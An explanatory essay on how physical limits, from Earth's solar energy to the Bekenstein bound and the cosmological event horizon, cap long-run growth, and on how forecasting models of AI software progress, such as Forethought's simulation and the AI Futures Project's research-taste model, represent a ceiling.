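Forethought uses the energy available to run AI chips to estimate how far chip production could grow. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and their share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude more, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

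The factor of 3,000 is generous. People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, so 3,000 times as much would be 6 × 10^16 watts. Solar panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight reaching the ground into electricity could not supply that even if they covered the whole planet. Covering a tenth of the land would supply roughly 40 times present use. With a factor of 40 instead of 3,000, the room for improvement on Earth is about 3.6 orders of magnitude.

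Capturing the sun's whole output would increase the energy supply by about another factor of a billion, or nine orders of magnitude. This figure is the simplest to calculate because astronomers know the sun's power well, but collecting that energy would take an enormous swarm of panels around the sun. The first steps depend on ordinary costs, such as the price of launches. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth once launches cost about $250 per kilogram, compared with about $1,500 now. Cooling is manageable, though critics often call it a fatal obstacle. Even with cheap launches to Earth orbit, we would still be very far from capturing the sun's whole output.

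Adding up the lines gives these totals, with the software figure both as published and as revised for training runs of 10^26 operations:

| What improves | Published total | Revised total |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 12 | 9 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 15 |
| The above, with all the energy available on Earth | 23 | 20 |
| The above, with the sun's whole output | 32 | 29 |

The totals assume that each area can reach its limit regardless of the others. Software that learns efficiently might need chips that use energy less efficiently, so the gains would not simply add up.

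### Why a distant ceiling allows faster progress

A higher ceiling also lets progress accelerate for longer and reach a higher speed. Suppose the returns to research, r, start at 2.4 and fall by the same amount with each doubling of software, reaching zero at the ceiling. Progress accelerates until r drops to 1, which happens after 58% of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. With λ at 0.3, as before, progress peaks at about 2.5 times its initial pace if the ceiling is 6 orders of magnitude away, and about 11 times if it is 16 orders of magnitude away.

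The effect almost vanishes if returns start only slightly above 1. At r = 1.2, Forethought's median, the pace of progress peaks a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after rising by less than 10% with the nearer ceiling or about 20% with the farther one. If that farther ceiling were 11 orders of magnitude away, progress would start to slow after fewer than two orders of magnitude. The remaining nine would still be physically possible, but each would take longer than the one before unless the supply of chips grew.

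*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also considers how fast progress could go in theory. Effective compute now takes about three years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every day, it would grow that much in ten days, about 100 times as fast. Some improvements made after training take only a day to test, and fruit flies can double their population, and so their total brainpower, within days. With daily doubling, the 12 orders of magnitude in the published software estimate would take 40 days.

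Forethought does not predict such a pace, and the delays in today's loops are far longer. Training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. AI could shorten all of these, but the easy gains in software may run out while the factories are still being built. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows. Later progress comes mainly from chips and energy, and is slow at first.

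There is also a limit to how fast the energy supply can grow, because building a power source takes energy. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day. The panel needs ten days to produce as much energy as it took to make, so an economy running on such panels could grow by at most 10% a day, even if nothing else limited its growth. If the panel needed a year instead, the energy supply could double no faster than about every eight months, and a 3,000-fold increase would take at least eight years.

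Forethought's estimates leave out laws, wars and deliberate pauses, which could hold progress back further. As for technical obstacles, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding also covers only recent progress, so it is useful evidence about the next one or two orders of magnitude but very weak evidence about the ninth.

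## Whether exponential growth can last for ever in a finite reachable universe

The sun's output limits only an economy that stays in the solar system. One that settled other stars would have far more to work with, and might seem able to keep growing by a constant percentage for ever. The usual argument that it could not rests on three claims:

- Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time.
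- Any exponential, however slow, eventually overtakes anything that grows with the cube of time.
- A given amount of matter and energy can yield only so much output.

Output is Y = vR, where R is the amount of resources within reach and v is output per unit of resources. If R never exceeds Ct³ and v never exceeds V, where t is time and C and V are constants, output never exceeds CVt³. Exponential growth would eventually pass that limit, so it has to end before then.

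The cube law restricts growth early, because a quantity proportional to t³ has a growth rate of 3/t. If an expansion at the speed of light began today, the volume within reach would be growing by 2% a year after 150 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.003% after 100,000 years. Matter is also unevenly spread. In *What is the upper limit of value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) note a gap of about a million light-years between the Milky Way's small satellite galaxies and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. A commenter at Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, points out that an economy that uses up whatever it reaches is even more limited, because its yearly supply comes only from the newest shell of space, which grows with the square of time.

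### The arithmetic of a few thousand years

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* adapts a calculation by Hanson. Growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years would multiply the world economy by about 3 × 10^70. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, even on a high estimate of its mass, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

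Faster growth would reach this point much sooner:

| Growth of the world economy | Time to grow 10^70-fold |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 8,140 years |
| 10% a year | 1,690 years |
| 30% a year | 610 years |
| Doubling every year | 233 years |
| Doubling every month | 19 years |

The comparison with the whole galaxy overstates the resources within reach, because a spacecraft could travel at most 233 light-years in 233 years, and only about 200,000 of the galaxy's stars are that close. Even counting only the atoms within reach, an economy that doubles every year would grow to one present-day world economy per atom after about 205 years. At that growth rate, a resource base millions of times smaller brings the limit forward by less than three decades.

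Energy would limit growth sooner than the number of atoms would. Karnofsky cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy that energy use growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century, would equal the output of all the stars in the galaxy within about 2,500 years. Magnus Vinding's essay *The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) estimates that turning all the galaxy's remaining ordinary matter into stars would allow only about 50 more years of such growth.

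### Whether value is tied to matter

None of this arithmetic matters if output per atom can rise without limit, so the claim that it cannot carries most of the weight.

Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, considered an economy that doubles every 15 years, as the world economy roughly did at the time. After 10,000 years it would have grown 10^200-fold. Even if it used all the matter within a million light-years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10^140 times better. Hanson used a gamble to illustrate how much better that is. Suppose someone at subsistence level is cautious enough that a hundredfold rise in income is worth only ten times as much to them. By their own preferences, they should turn down a guarantee of today's average income, which is twenty times subsistence, and instead roll 69 ten-sided dice,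 receiving the 10^140-fold income only if every die came up 1. Hanson finds it implausible that any way of living could be worth such a bet.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. If people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop them from having everything they want. In a follow-up, *Robin's atoms* (Econlib, 2009), he imagined a universe with one inhabitant and one excellent virtual-reality machine, in which anything the inhabitant thinks of happens. He asked why we shouldn't call that person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

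Caplan is right that value and mass need not rise together. A modern phone contains less metal than an old one and is worth far more to its owner. But satisfying every wish need not produce infinite value. A commenter on Econlib observed that a person who satisfies the most important wishes first gains less from each later one. Infinitely many such gains can add up to a finite total. The machine also needs computing power, which its owner could otherwise use to run more or faster minds.

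Energy prices pose a further difficulty for endless growth. Suppose value keeps growing while the energy supply stays fixed and energy's share of spending falls towards zero. A small part of one person's income would eventually buy the entire supply. If everyone still needs energy, its price will rise long before then, and energy will become a weak link that puts a ceiling on output.

Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* makes very generous assumptions about how far growth could continue. Suppose the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world economy produces in a year, a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds, and every atom in the galaxy is a person having a perfect year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds (Karnofsky's figure is ten times too high, which hardly affects the result), so total value would be about 3 × 10^77 times today's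 output. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better than perfect.

Karnofsky accepts that this does not prove such growth impossible. But people or AI systems who understood how to arrange matter for the greatest value would probably do so quickly and then approach the limit. It would be odd if they instead increased that value by 2% a year for thousands of years.

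### What a finite number of states rules out

A stricter argument uses the physics of information. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on the information that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold:

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that this allows about 10^106 bits in the Milky Way and about 10^122 in the part of the universe we could ever reach. A region that holds a finite number of bits has a finite number of distinguishable states. If we rank these states from worst to best, the best is only finitely many steps above the worst.

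A commenter at Overcoming Bias pointed out that a limit on the number of states does not limit how much anyone values each one. Sandberg and Manheim answer that a value can affect a decision only if some brain or computer can represent it and compare it with others. Brains and computers are physical too, so they can represent only finitely many values.

This argument shows that growth must end but says little about when, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible states. The date depends on what value is assumed to be proportional to:

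| Upper limit on output | Largest possible increase | How long 2% growth could last |
|---|---|---|
| One present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy | 10^70 | 8,140 years |
| One present-day world economy per bit the galaxy can store | 10^106 | 12,300 years |
| One present-day world economy per bit the reachable universe can store | 10^122 | 14,200 years |
| Value proportional to the number of states of the galaxy | 2 to the power 10^106 | about 10^107 years |

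The first three limits differ enormously in size, yet they postpone the end of growth by only about 6,000 years. The last one postpones it until long after every star has burned out, but it would require beings who value the best arrangement of matter almost unimaginably more than other arrangements, which is hard to believe of anything like a human mind. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, Hanson similarly restricts the limit on value to "human-like psychologies". So known physics excludes exponential growth for ever, but the figure of about 8,000 years also depends on an assumption about what future beings will value.

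Sandberg and Manheim are less careful about this when they call it inescapable that long-run economic growth will be at most polynomial, meaning no faster than some fixed power of time. Their appendix allows that the largest value a civilisation can represent might grow exponentially with its space, energy and time, so their conclusion follows only if value stays roughly in proportion to physical resources. They support this assumption with examples. In one, all the mass of the galaxy instantly becomes people, each producing 10^100 dollars' worth of goods every year for 100,000 years, and the return on everything humanity could invest today is still only 0.3% a year.

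Exponential growth ends even without a strict maximum on output per unit of resources, provided that output per unit rises more slowly than every exponential. Suppose research input grows with the cube of time, as the resources within reach do, and ideas get harder to find at the rate in the earlier example, with β = 3 and no duplicated work. Knowledge then grows as t^(4/3) without a ceiling, but output still grows only as a power of time. A strict maximum is needed if the returns to automated research stay above 1, because knowledge would otherwise go to infinity under the growth equation.

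### The fastest possible computer

Physics limits how fast a computer can run as well as how much it can store. A system can pass through at most about 6 × 10^33 distinguishable states per second for each joule of energy it contains. This limit, known as the Margolus–Levitin bound, applies even to reversible computers, which could avoid Landauer's limit.

The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the bound to an imaginary "ultimate laptop", a computer that uses the entire energy of one kilogram of matter. That energy is 9 × 10^16 joules, which would allow about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd rounded this to 10^51 and estimated that the machine could store 10^31 bits. In the passage Vinding quotes, he calculated that computers would reach this level in about 250 years if their performance kept doubling every two years. No engineer knows how to build such a machine, which would have to control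 matter as hot as a nuclear explosion.

Spreading through space would not keep exponential growth going for long. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could not keep doubling its processing power at the pace of Moore's law for more than 600 years. Vinding reports that Krauss later reduced the figure to under 400 years.

### How much of the universe anyone can reach

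Over billions of years, even growth with the cube of time is too optimistic. The universe is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. Distant galaxies recede so fast that light leaving Earth today will never catch up with them. The boundary of the region we can still affect is called the cosmological event horizon. Its present distance is

χ = c ∫ dt/a(t), from now to infinity

where a(t) measures how much the universe has expanded. If a grows fast enough, the integral is finite, just as the blow-up condition's integral is finite for singular growth. Here a finite result means that light sent out for ever still covers only a limited region.

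Sandberg and Manheim put this distance at 14.5 billion light-years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, used more recent measurements and obtained about 16.5 billion. A region of that radius contains some 20 billion galaxies and is less than a twentieth of the volume astronomers can observe. The region is shrinking, so each year of delay puts three or four more galaxies permanently out of reach.

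A single connected economy could use even less of the universe. Once a spacecraft travelling at the speed of light had gone more than half the distance to the horizon, no message from it could ever reach Earth. Only an eighth of the reachable galaxies lie within that half, so settlers in the rest could never trade with Earth or send it their discoveries. Eventually the expansion of the universe will cut off each group of galaxies held together by gravity from all the others, leaving it with a fixed stock of matter.

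Expansion through space contributes little to exponential growth. Going from one star to the galaxy's 200 billion would double resources about 37 times, and going from one galaxy to 20 billion would double them about 34 more times. Growth of 2% a year would produce 71 doublings in 2,500 years, but expansion at the speed of light would take tens of thousands of years for the first 37 and many billions for the other 34.

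### Thinking for ever on a finite supply of energy

A civilisation with a fixed stock of energy could keep its yearly output constant for only a limited time. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that it might still think for ever, because each thought could use less energy than the last as the expanding universe cooled.

Suppose a civilisation uses half its energy for a billion thoughts. It then waits until it can run at half the temperature, where each thought takes half as much energy, so a quarter of the original energy is enough for another billion. An eighth is enough for a third billion at a quarter of the temperature, and so on. The energy never runs out, and the total number of thoughts has no limit. But each round takes longer than the last, because colder minds think more slowly and must hibernate for longer and longer to shed their heat. The number of thoughts per year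 therefore falls towards zero, so Dyson's scheme would remove the ceiling on total thought but would not allow exponential growth.

The scheme also requires the temperature to keep falling, and accelerating expansion prevents that. The horizon of an accelerating universe emits faint radiation with a temperature of about 2 × 10^−30 kelvin, and no lasting process can run colder than its surroundings without spending energy on cooling. Correcting an error therefore takes a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of corrections. Krauss and Starkman (1999), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, go further and conclude that eternal sentient life made of matter is implausible in any universe. Dyson later replied that their general objection works against digital minds but not against minds that store information in continuous quantities, though his reply does not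 help in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating.

Even if thinking must end, civilisations might be able to do much more of it by waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, start from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is proportional to temperature. Space is now at 2.7 kelvin. After more than a trillion years, it will have cooled to about the temperature of the cosmological horizon, and the same energy will erase about 10^30 times as many bits. They suggest that advanced civilisations may therefore be dormant, which would explain why astronomers have not seen any.

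Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a computer can transfer its disorder to any system that is more orderly than it needs to be, instead of releasing heat into empty space. For example, if all the molecules of a gas are in the left half of a box, letting one of them wander through the whole box can absorb one bit of disorder. At any temperature, the system gains one bit of disorder for each bit the computer transfers. The universe today is full of such systems, so a civilisation can use them now without losing anything.

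The reply refutes the claim that a civilisation must wait to use these resources well. Waiting may even waste them, because burning stars destroy much of the order that a computer could have used. Cold surroundings could still become useful in the distant future, once systems such as stars are gone. In any case, a gain by a factor of 10^30 is only about 100 doublings, which growth of 2% a year would reach in about 3,500 years.

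### A long slow phase and a possible early peak

If value stays roughly proportional to resources, exponential growth gives way to growth no faster than a small power of time. That phase could last for billions of years, at percentage rates too low for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Output then approaches a ceiling as the cosmic horizon puts further matter out of reach, and it must eventually decline as the energy runs out.

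The next few centuries could go very differently and still fit this sequence. Vinding argues that growth rates must fall to near zero soon on a cosmic timescale, and that they may already have peaked. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and by about 3.5% half a century later. Vinding's illustrative model assumes that growth rates fall with each doubling of the economy after 1965 in the same way that they rose with each doubling before it. Growth is then 1.8% a year in 2037, 1% in 2082 and 0.13% in 2992. The economy adds close to $3 trillion a year throughout the later period, so growth is nearly linear.

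The evidence for the model is weak, since it extrapolates from a single peak, and the physical limits are far too distant to have caused a slowdown in the 1970s. Vinding gives it only some weight and also considers Hanson's opposite forecast. Based on past jumps in the growth rate, Hanson expected a new period in which the economy doubles about every two weeks. Growth that would take 10,000 years at the old rate would then take less than 30. The physical limits don't show which future is more likely, but they do imply that Hanson's period of rapid growth would be short.

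### Physics that could change the answer

The least settled part of this account is dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. The event horizon exists if w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, stays below −1/3. Sandberg and Manheim cite a measured value of −0.98, give or take 0.06, but w may change over time. In March 2025, the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. The evidence ranged in strength from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data the team included. The horizon would disappear only if w rose above −1/3 and stayed there.

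Even that would not bring back exponential growth. In a universe containing only ordinary and dark matter, the amount of matter that light can reach grows in proportion to time, so settlers would acquire matter at a steady rate. They could use it for ever only if it is stable. Many theories predict that protons eventually decay, though no experiment has observed this. Sandberg and Manheim stress that several independent parts of present physics would all have to be wrong for settlement to continue indefinitely.

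Exponential growth for ever would require something more radical. Faster-than-light travel would remove the cube law, but under relativity it would also make it possible to send messages into the past. Unlimited information storage would remove the limit on distinguishable states, but Sandberg and Manheim point out that it would also make a perpetual-motion machine possible. Krauss and Starkman mention the less drastic possibility that strong gravity might open a route into new "baby universes". The physicist Frank Tipler described a collapsing universe in which infinite computation takes place before the final instant. That would literally be singular growth, but it requires the universe's expansion to reverse.

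## How models of AI progress represent the limit

Forecasts of AI progress usually cover the few years or decades around the transition to superhuman AI, which is too short a period for the size of the universe to matter. The nearest limits in that period are on money, chips, software and research skill. Modellers have to decide which of these have a ceiling, how high it is, and how progress slows as it gets closer. These choices almost entirely determine some of their results and hardly affect others.

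### Limits on the way to full automation

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on *biological anchors* estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, then projected when a developer could afford it. The projection multiplies spending on a training run, computing power per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms. Each grows exponentially at first and then levels off. Spending, for example, levels off at about 1% of a large economy's GDP and can then grow only as fast as that economy.

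These ceilings can delay the forecast date, or prevent the system from ever being built if it requires more than anyone can ever buy. Cotra's median date was 2050. The calculation ends when the system becomes affordable, so it has no implications for growth afterwards.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, estimate the training requirement in the same way and add feedback from automated research. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both divide AI research into many tasks, and the share that AI can do rises from 20% to 100% as effective compute grows. Automated tasks add to research input, which the semi-endogenous law converts into more efficient software. This raises effective compute, which automates more tasks.

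By definition, the share of automated tasks cannot exceed 100%, but effective compute can keep rising after AI does every task because the semi-endogenous law has no ceiling. Such a model needs a separate assumption to include a maximum for software or chips. AI Futures Project notes that both models continue past full automation, but that neither is claimed to handle that period well.

### A ceiling on software

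Forethought's 2025 simulation, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, covers only that later period, starting when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The supply of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software.

The simulation uses the semi-endogenous law, with research labour proportional to the level of software. Doubling that labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, where p is λ multiplied by labour's share in research. Because r = p/β in this version, each doubling of software takes

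2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. To prevent a singularity, the simulation lowers r as software improves, by repeating four steps:

1. Double the level of software.
2. Add the time this doubling took to the total time elapsed.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
4. Subtract r₀/N from r, where r₀ is its starting value and N is the number of doublings between the starting level and the ceiling.

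After N doublings r is zero, and the next doubling would take infinitely long. Since p stays fixed, lowering r is equivalent to raising β, so ideas get harder to find at an increasing rate. With the median inputs, β starts at 0.25 and reaches 3 by the time r has fallen to 0.1. A β of 3 is close to estimates for the whole US economy.

The median inputs are p = 0.3, r = 1.2 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, a figure that comes from comparing AI training with human learning. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes it improve eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11 days. Eleven orders of magnitude are 36.5 doublings, which would bring r down to 1 after about six. But the study's notes treat each order of magnitude as a year of recent progress and count four doublings a year, which makes N equal to 44. On that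 conversion, r drops below 1 at the eighth doubling:

| Doublings completed | Gain in software | Time elapsed | r | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 8 | 256-fold | 2.7 months | 0.98 | 10 days |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 7.3 months | 0.65 | 17 days |
| 26 | 67 million-fold | 12 months | 0.49 | 41 days |
| 30 | 1 billion-fold | 20 months | 0.38 | 3.8 months |
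| 36 | 69 billion-fold | 8.4 years | 0.22 | 5.3 years |
| 40 | 1 trillion-fold | 130 years | 0.11 | 290 years |
| 43 | 9 trillion-fold | 18,000 years | 0.03 | 600,000 years |

Progress accelerates for less than three months and peaks at only 16% above its starting speed. Software improves a billionfold within 20 months, but the next thousandfold gain takes nearly 130 years, so in practice software levels off far below its nominal ceiling. Going from half the ceiling to the ceiling itself takes 600,000 years, whereas growth in the earlier logistic example went from half the ceiling to 99% of it in seven months.

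The number of doublings is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. Forethought reports its results in years of overall AI progress and assumes that software has contributed half of that progress. If software doubles four times a year, ten years of overall progress equal 80 doublings. The most distant ceiling in the simulation is 16 years of progress away, or only 64 doublings by the notes' conversion. Yet some runs achieve ten years of progress, so the simulation must use a different conversion somewhere, perhaps eight doublings a year. If N were 88, r would drop below 1 at the fifteenth doubling, and software would double about 35 times in the first year instead of 26. Under any conversion, r reaches 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

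### What the simulation found

Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges around the medians. The initial speed-up varied from 2 to 32, r from 0.4 to 3.6, p from 0.15 to 0.6, and the distance to the ceiling from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The results were:

| Overall AI progress | Chance of achieving it within one year | Chance of achieving it within four months |
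|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and warns readers not to trust the exact numbers.

The initial speed-up affects only how fast everything happens. If it is twice as large, software goes through the same levels in half the time and stops at the same ceiling. The other inputs interact more. This table gives the number of times software doubles in the first year, with the speed-up and p at their medians and the conversion from the notes:

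| Starting value of r | Ceiling 24 doublings away | Ceiling 44 doublings away | Ceiling 64 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| 2.4 | 24 | 43 | 61 |

If r starts well below 1, progress soon slows, so the height of the ceiling makes little difference. If r starts at 2.4, software gets close to any of the three ceilings within a year, and the ceiling largely determines the result. The distance to the limit therefore matters most to people who already expect high returns to research.

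### How the ten-year result depends on the ceiling

A commenter on Forethought's study changed the simulation's treatment of the limit and left the other inputs alone. Davidson also reran it with a wider range of ceilings. Their results show how strongly the chance of ten years' progress within one year depends on these assumptions:

| Treatment of the limit | Chance of ten years' progress within one year |
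|---|---|
| No ceiling | about 60% |
| Ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, r constant until software reaches it | 33% |
| The same ceiling, r falling steadily | 18% |
| r falling steadily, upper end of the range raised by 6 orders of magnitude | about 25% |

Without a ceiling, r is above 1 in about 60% of runs, and most of these reach infinity within a year. With a ceiling and constant returns, a run needs both an r above 1 and a ceiling more than ten orders of magnitude away. Each condition holds in about 60% of runs, so together they give roughly the one-third chance observed. Making r fall steadily nearly halves the chance again, so how returns decline matters about as much as where the ceiling is.

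The three-year result is much more robust. The steady fall in r lowers it by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and Davidson's wider range barely changes it. Three years of progress requires improvement of about three orders of magnitude, and even the nearest ceiling in the simulation is six orders of magnitude away.

Forethought also ran a version in which AI's contribution to research builds up over five years instead of arriving all at once. That version starts from less advanced software, so Forethought raised the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to the ceiling to 14 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years' progress within one year was 59%, almost the same as before, but the chance of ten years' progress within one year rose to 32%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ceiling, because r changed too.

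Forethought concludes that AI progress will not become 30 times faster over a whole year without a major change of paradigm. This follows directly from the range of ceilings in its simulation. Thirty years of progress would require 30 orders of magnitude, and the highest ceiling in the simulation is 16. The conclusion is therefore the same for any value of r, and its reliability depends on the guesses used to set the range.

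One commenter on Forethought's study criticized those guesses, asking why better learning algorithms should improve on the brain by a factor of 3 to 30 instead of 300 or three million, since known physical limits barely restrict the answer. The commenter also worried that the study's equations and statistics would make readers overestimate the evidence. Davidson explained that the factors came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess, and agreed that the range should probably be much wider, which would make very large explosions more likely.

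Davidson also gave a reason to expect smaller gains. In the simulation, if the returns to software research (r) start at 4, they stay above 1 for three quarters of the way to the ceiling. Davidson thinks r could easily fall below 1 after only a few orders of magnitude of progress, even if the ceiling is 15 orders of magnitude away. Returns might also stay high until software is very close to its limit. Researchers have no data on which is more realistic, because they have never observed a technology like this near its limit.

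The training figures from 2026 suggest a nearer ceiling. With the revised range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude from the section on software, only 40% of runs would have a ceiling more than ten orders of magnitude away, down from 60%. The revision removes the runs with the most distant ceilings, which are the most likely to achieve ten years of progress within one. If the other inputs stayed the same, the ten-year result would therefore fall by more than a third. The three-year result would change much less.

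### A ceiling on research taste

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, limits a different quantity. In its model, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run and how much it learns from each one. How much it learns depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and interpreting the results. Once AI has automated coding, computing power limits the number of experiments, so better taste becomes the main source of acceleration.

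AI Futures Project asks whether improvements in taste could keep accelerating progress without more computing power or better coding. It calls this a *taste-only singularity*. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and let β again measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of the pace of research then takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, which is the familiar condition that r must exceed 1, with m/β as r. The exponent has no factor p because b compares successive doublings of the pace of research, whereas Forethought's formula compares successive doublings of software.

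In the median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so b is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If b stayed at that value, the pace of research would still grow without limit, eventually as about the 3.8th power of time. The older *AI 2027* model had a b of about 0.7, so each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, and the pace becomes infinite after about 3.3 times the first doubling time.

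In 38% of the new model's simulations, b is below 1, so taste alone would produce a singularity. In 17%, b is below 0.7. The model also happens to give a 38% probability that AI will go from superhuman coding to superintelligence at least as fast as in the median *AI 2027* forecast. This is a separate result, because progress can be fast without a taste-only singularity. Computing power keeps growing in this model, and better coding still helps a little.

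The project describes the last stage of its model as "asymptoting at the limits of intelligence", and the rest of its explanation shows that this limit is part of the equations. The project left the limits of intelligence out of its calculation of b for simplicity, but says they slow progress somewhat in the full model. The developers also say that the model limits research taste, so taste grows more slowly than an exponential, though an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. The December 2025 announcement gives no figure for the maximum.

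The calculation behind the 38% chance of a taste-only singularity ignores the ceiling. "Singularity" here means that progress would accelerate to infinity if nothing else changed. In the full simulation, research taste levels off even when b starts below 1.

The time needed to reach superintelligence also depends little on the ceiling, unless the ceiling is close to that level. AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as being better than the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, at nearly all cognitive tasks. By default, its model sets the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile to 3.7 times the median. A superintelligent researcher, defined in the same way, is two more steps of that size ahead, at 3.7³, or about 51 times the median. It makes little difference to the time needed to reach 51 whether the maximum is a thousand or a million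 times the median. A maximum of 60 would matter much more, because progress would already be slowing as AI approached superintelligence.

With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the wider economy. The adjustment does not concern how far research taste can rise.

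To forecast when AI will automate coding, AI Futures Project's model extrapolates METR's time horizon on a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. AI Futures Project chose this curve because a system that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon. An infinite horizon, like an infinite number of tasks per mistake, is compatible with a limit on research taste.

In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, after improving its modelling and evidence. Those changes concern when the transition will come. If the ceiling is far above human level, exactly how far above barely affects that timing.

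### Results that depend on the ceiling, and limits on speed

A ceiling has the least effect on early progress. Whether progress initially accelerates depends on r, or on m and β, and the time to reach a level modestly above human ability depends mainly on those values and the initial speed-up. The ceiling matters for the total gain from software, the highest speed of progress and the chance of gaining ten or more orders of magnitude in a short time. It also determines where software finally levels off, although in Forethought's simulation progress almost stops well before that point. The simulation holds the supply of chips fixed, so AI as a whole could still improve if that supply grew.

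The highest speed also depends on rate limits, which these models mostly leave out. Forethought, for example, holds p constant, which leaves out the limit on dividing up research that Trammell of Epoch AI proposed. The simulation also has no minimum doubling time. When r starts at 2.4, software at its fastest doubles every day and a half if the ceiling is 44 doublings away, and every 14 hours if it is 64 doublings away.

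A limit on how fast software improves could rule out the most dramatic results even if software had no ceiling. If each year of overall progress takes eight software doublings, ten years of progress in one year requires 80 doublings, or one every four and a half days on average. Three years of progress requires 24 doublings, or one every 15 days. If training, testing and coordination prevented software from doubling more often than once a week, three years of progress in one year would still be possible, but ten would not.

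## How long-run economic forecasts treat growth

Forecasts of the whole economy over a century or more rarely include a ceiling, though models of AI progress often put one on software or research skill. Most forecasters fit a curve to past growth and extend it. Depending on the curve, the same historical data can produce a forecast of infinite output within decades, steady growth for centuries, or a sudden jump to a much faster rate.

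### A population forecast for November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. They fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The formula reaches infinity late in 2026, and they named the day as Friday 13 November, with a margin of error of five and a half years. The curve is close to the simplest hyperbola, a power law with an exponent of 2.

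Animals that compete for limited food multiply more slowly as their numbers rise, which produces a logistic curve. The three researchers suggested that people are different because they can communicate, so a larger population cooperates better against nature and grows faster. They also argued for deliberate population control. Time reported that year that von Foerster did not take the prediction of an infinite population literally.

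The formula held up well for more than three decades:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

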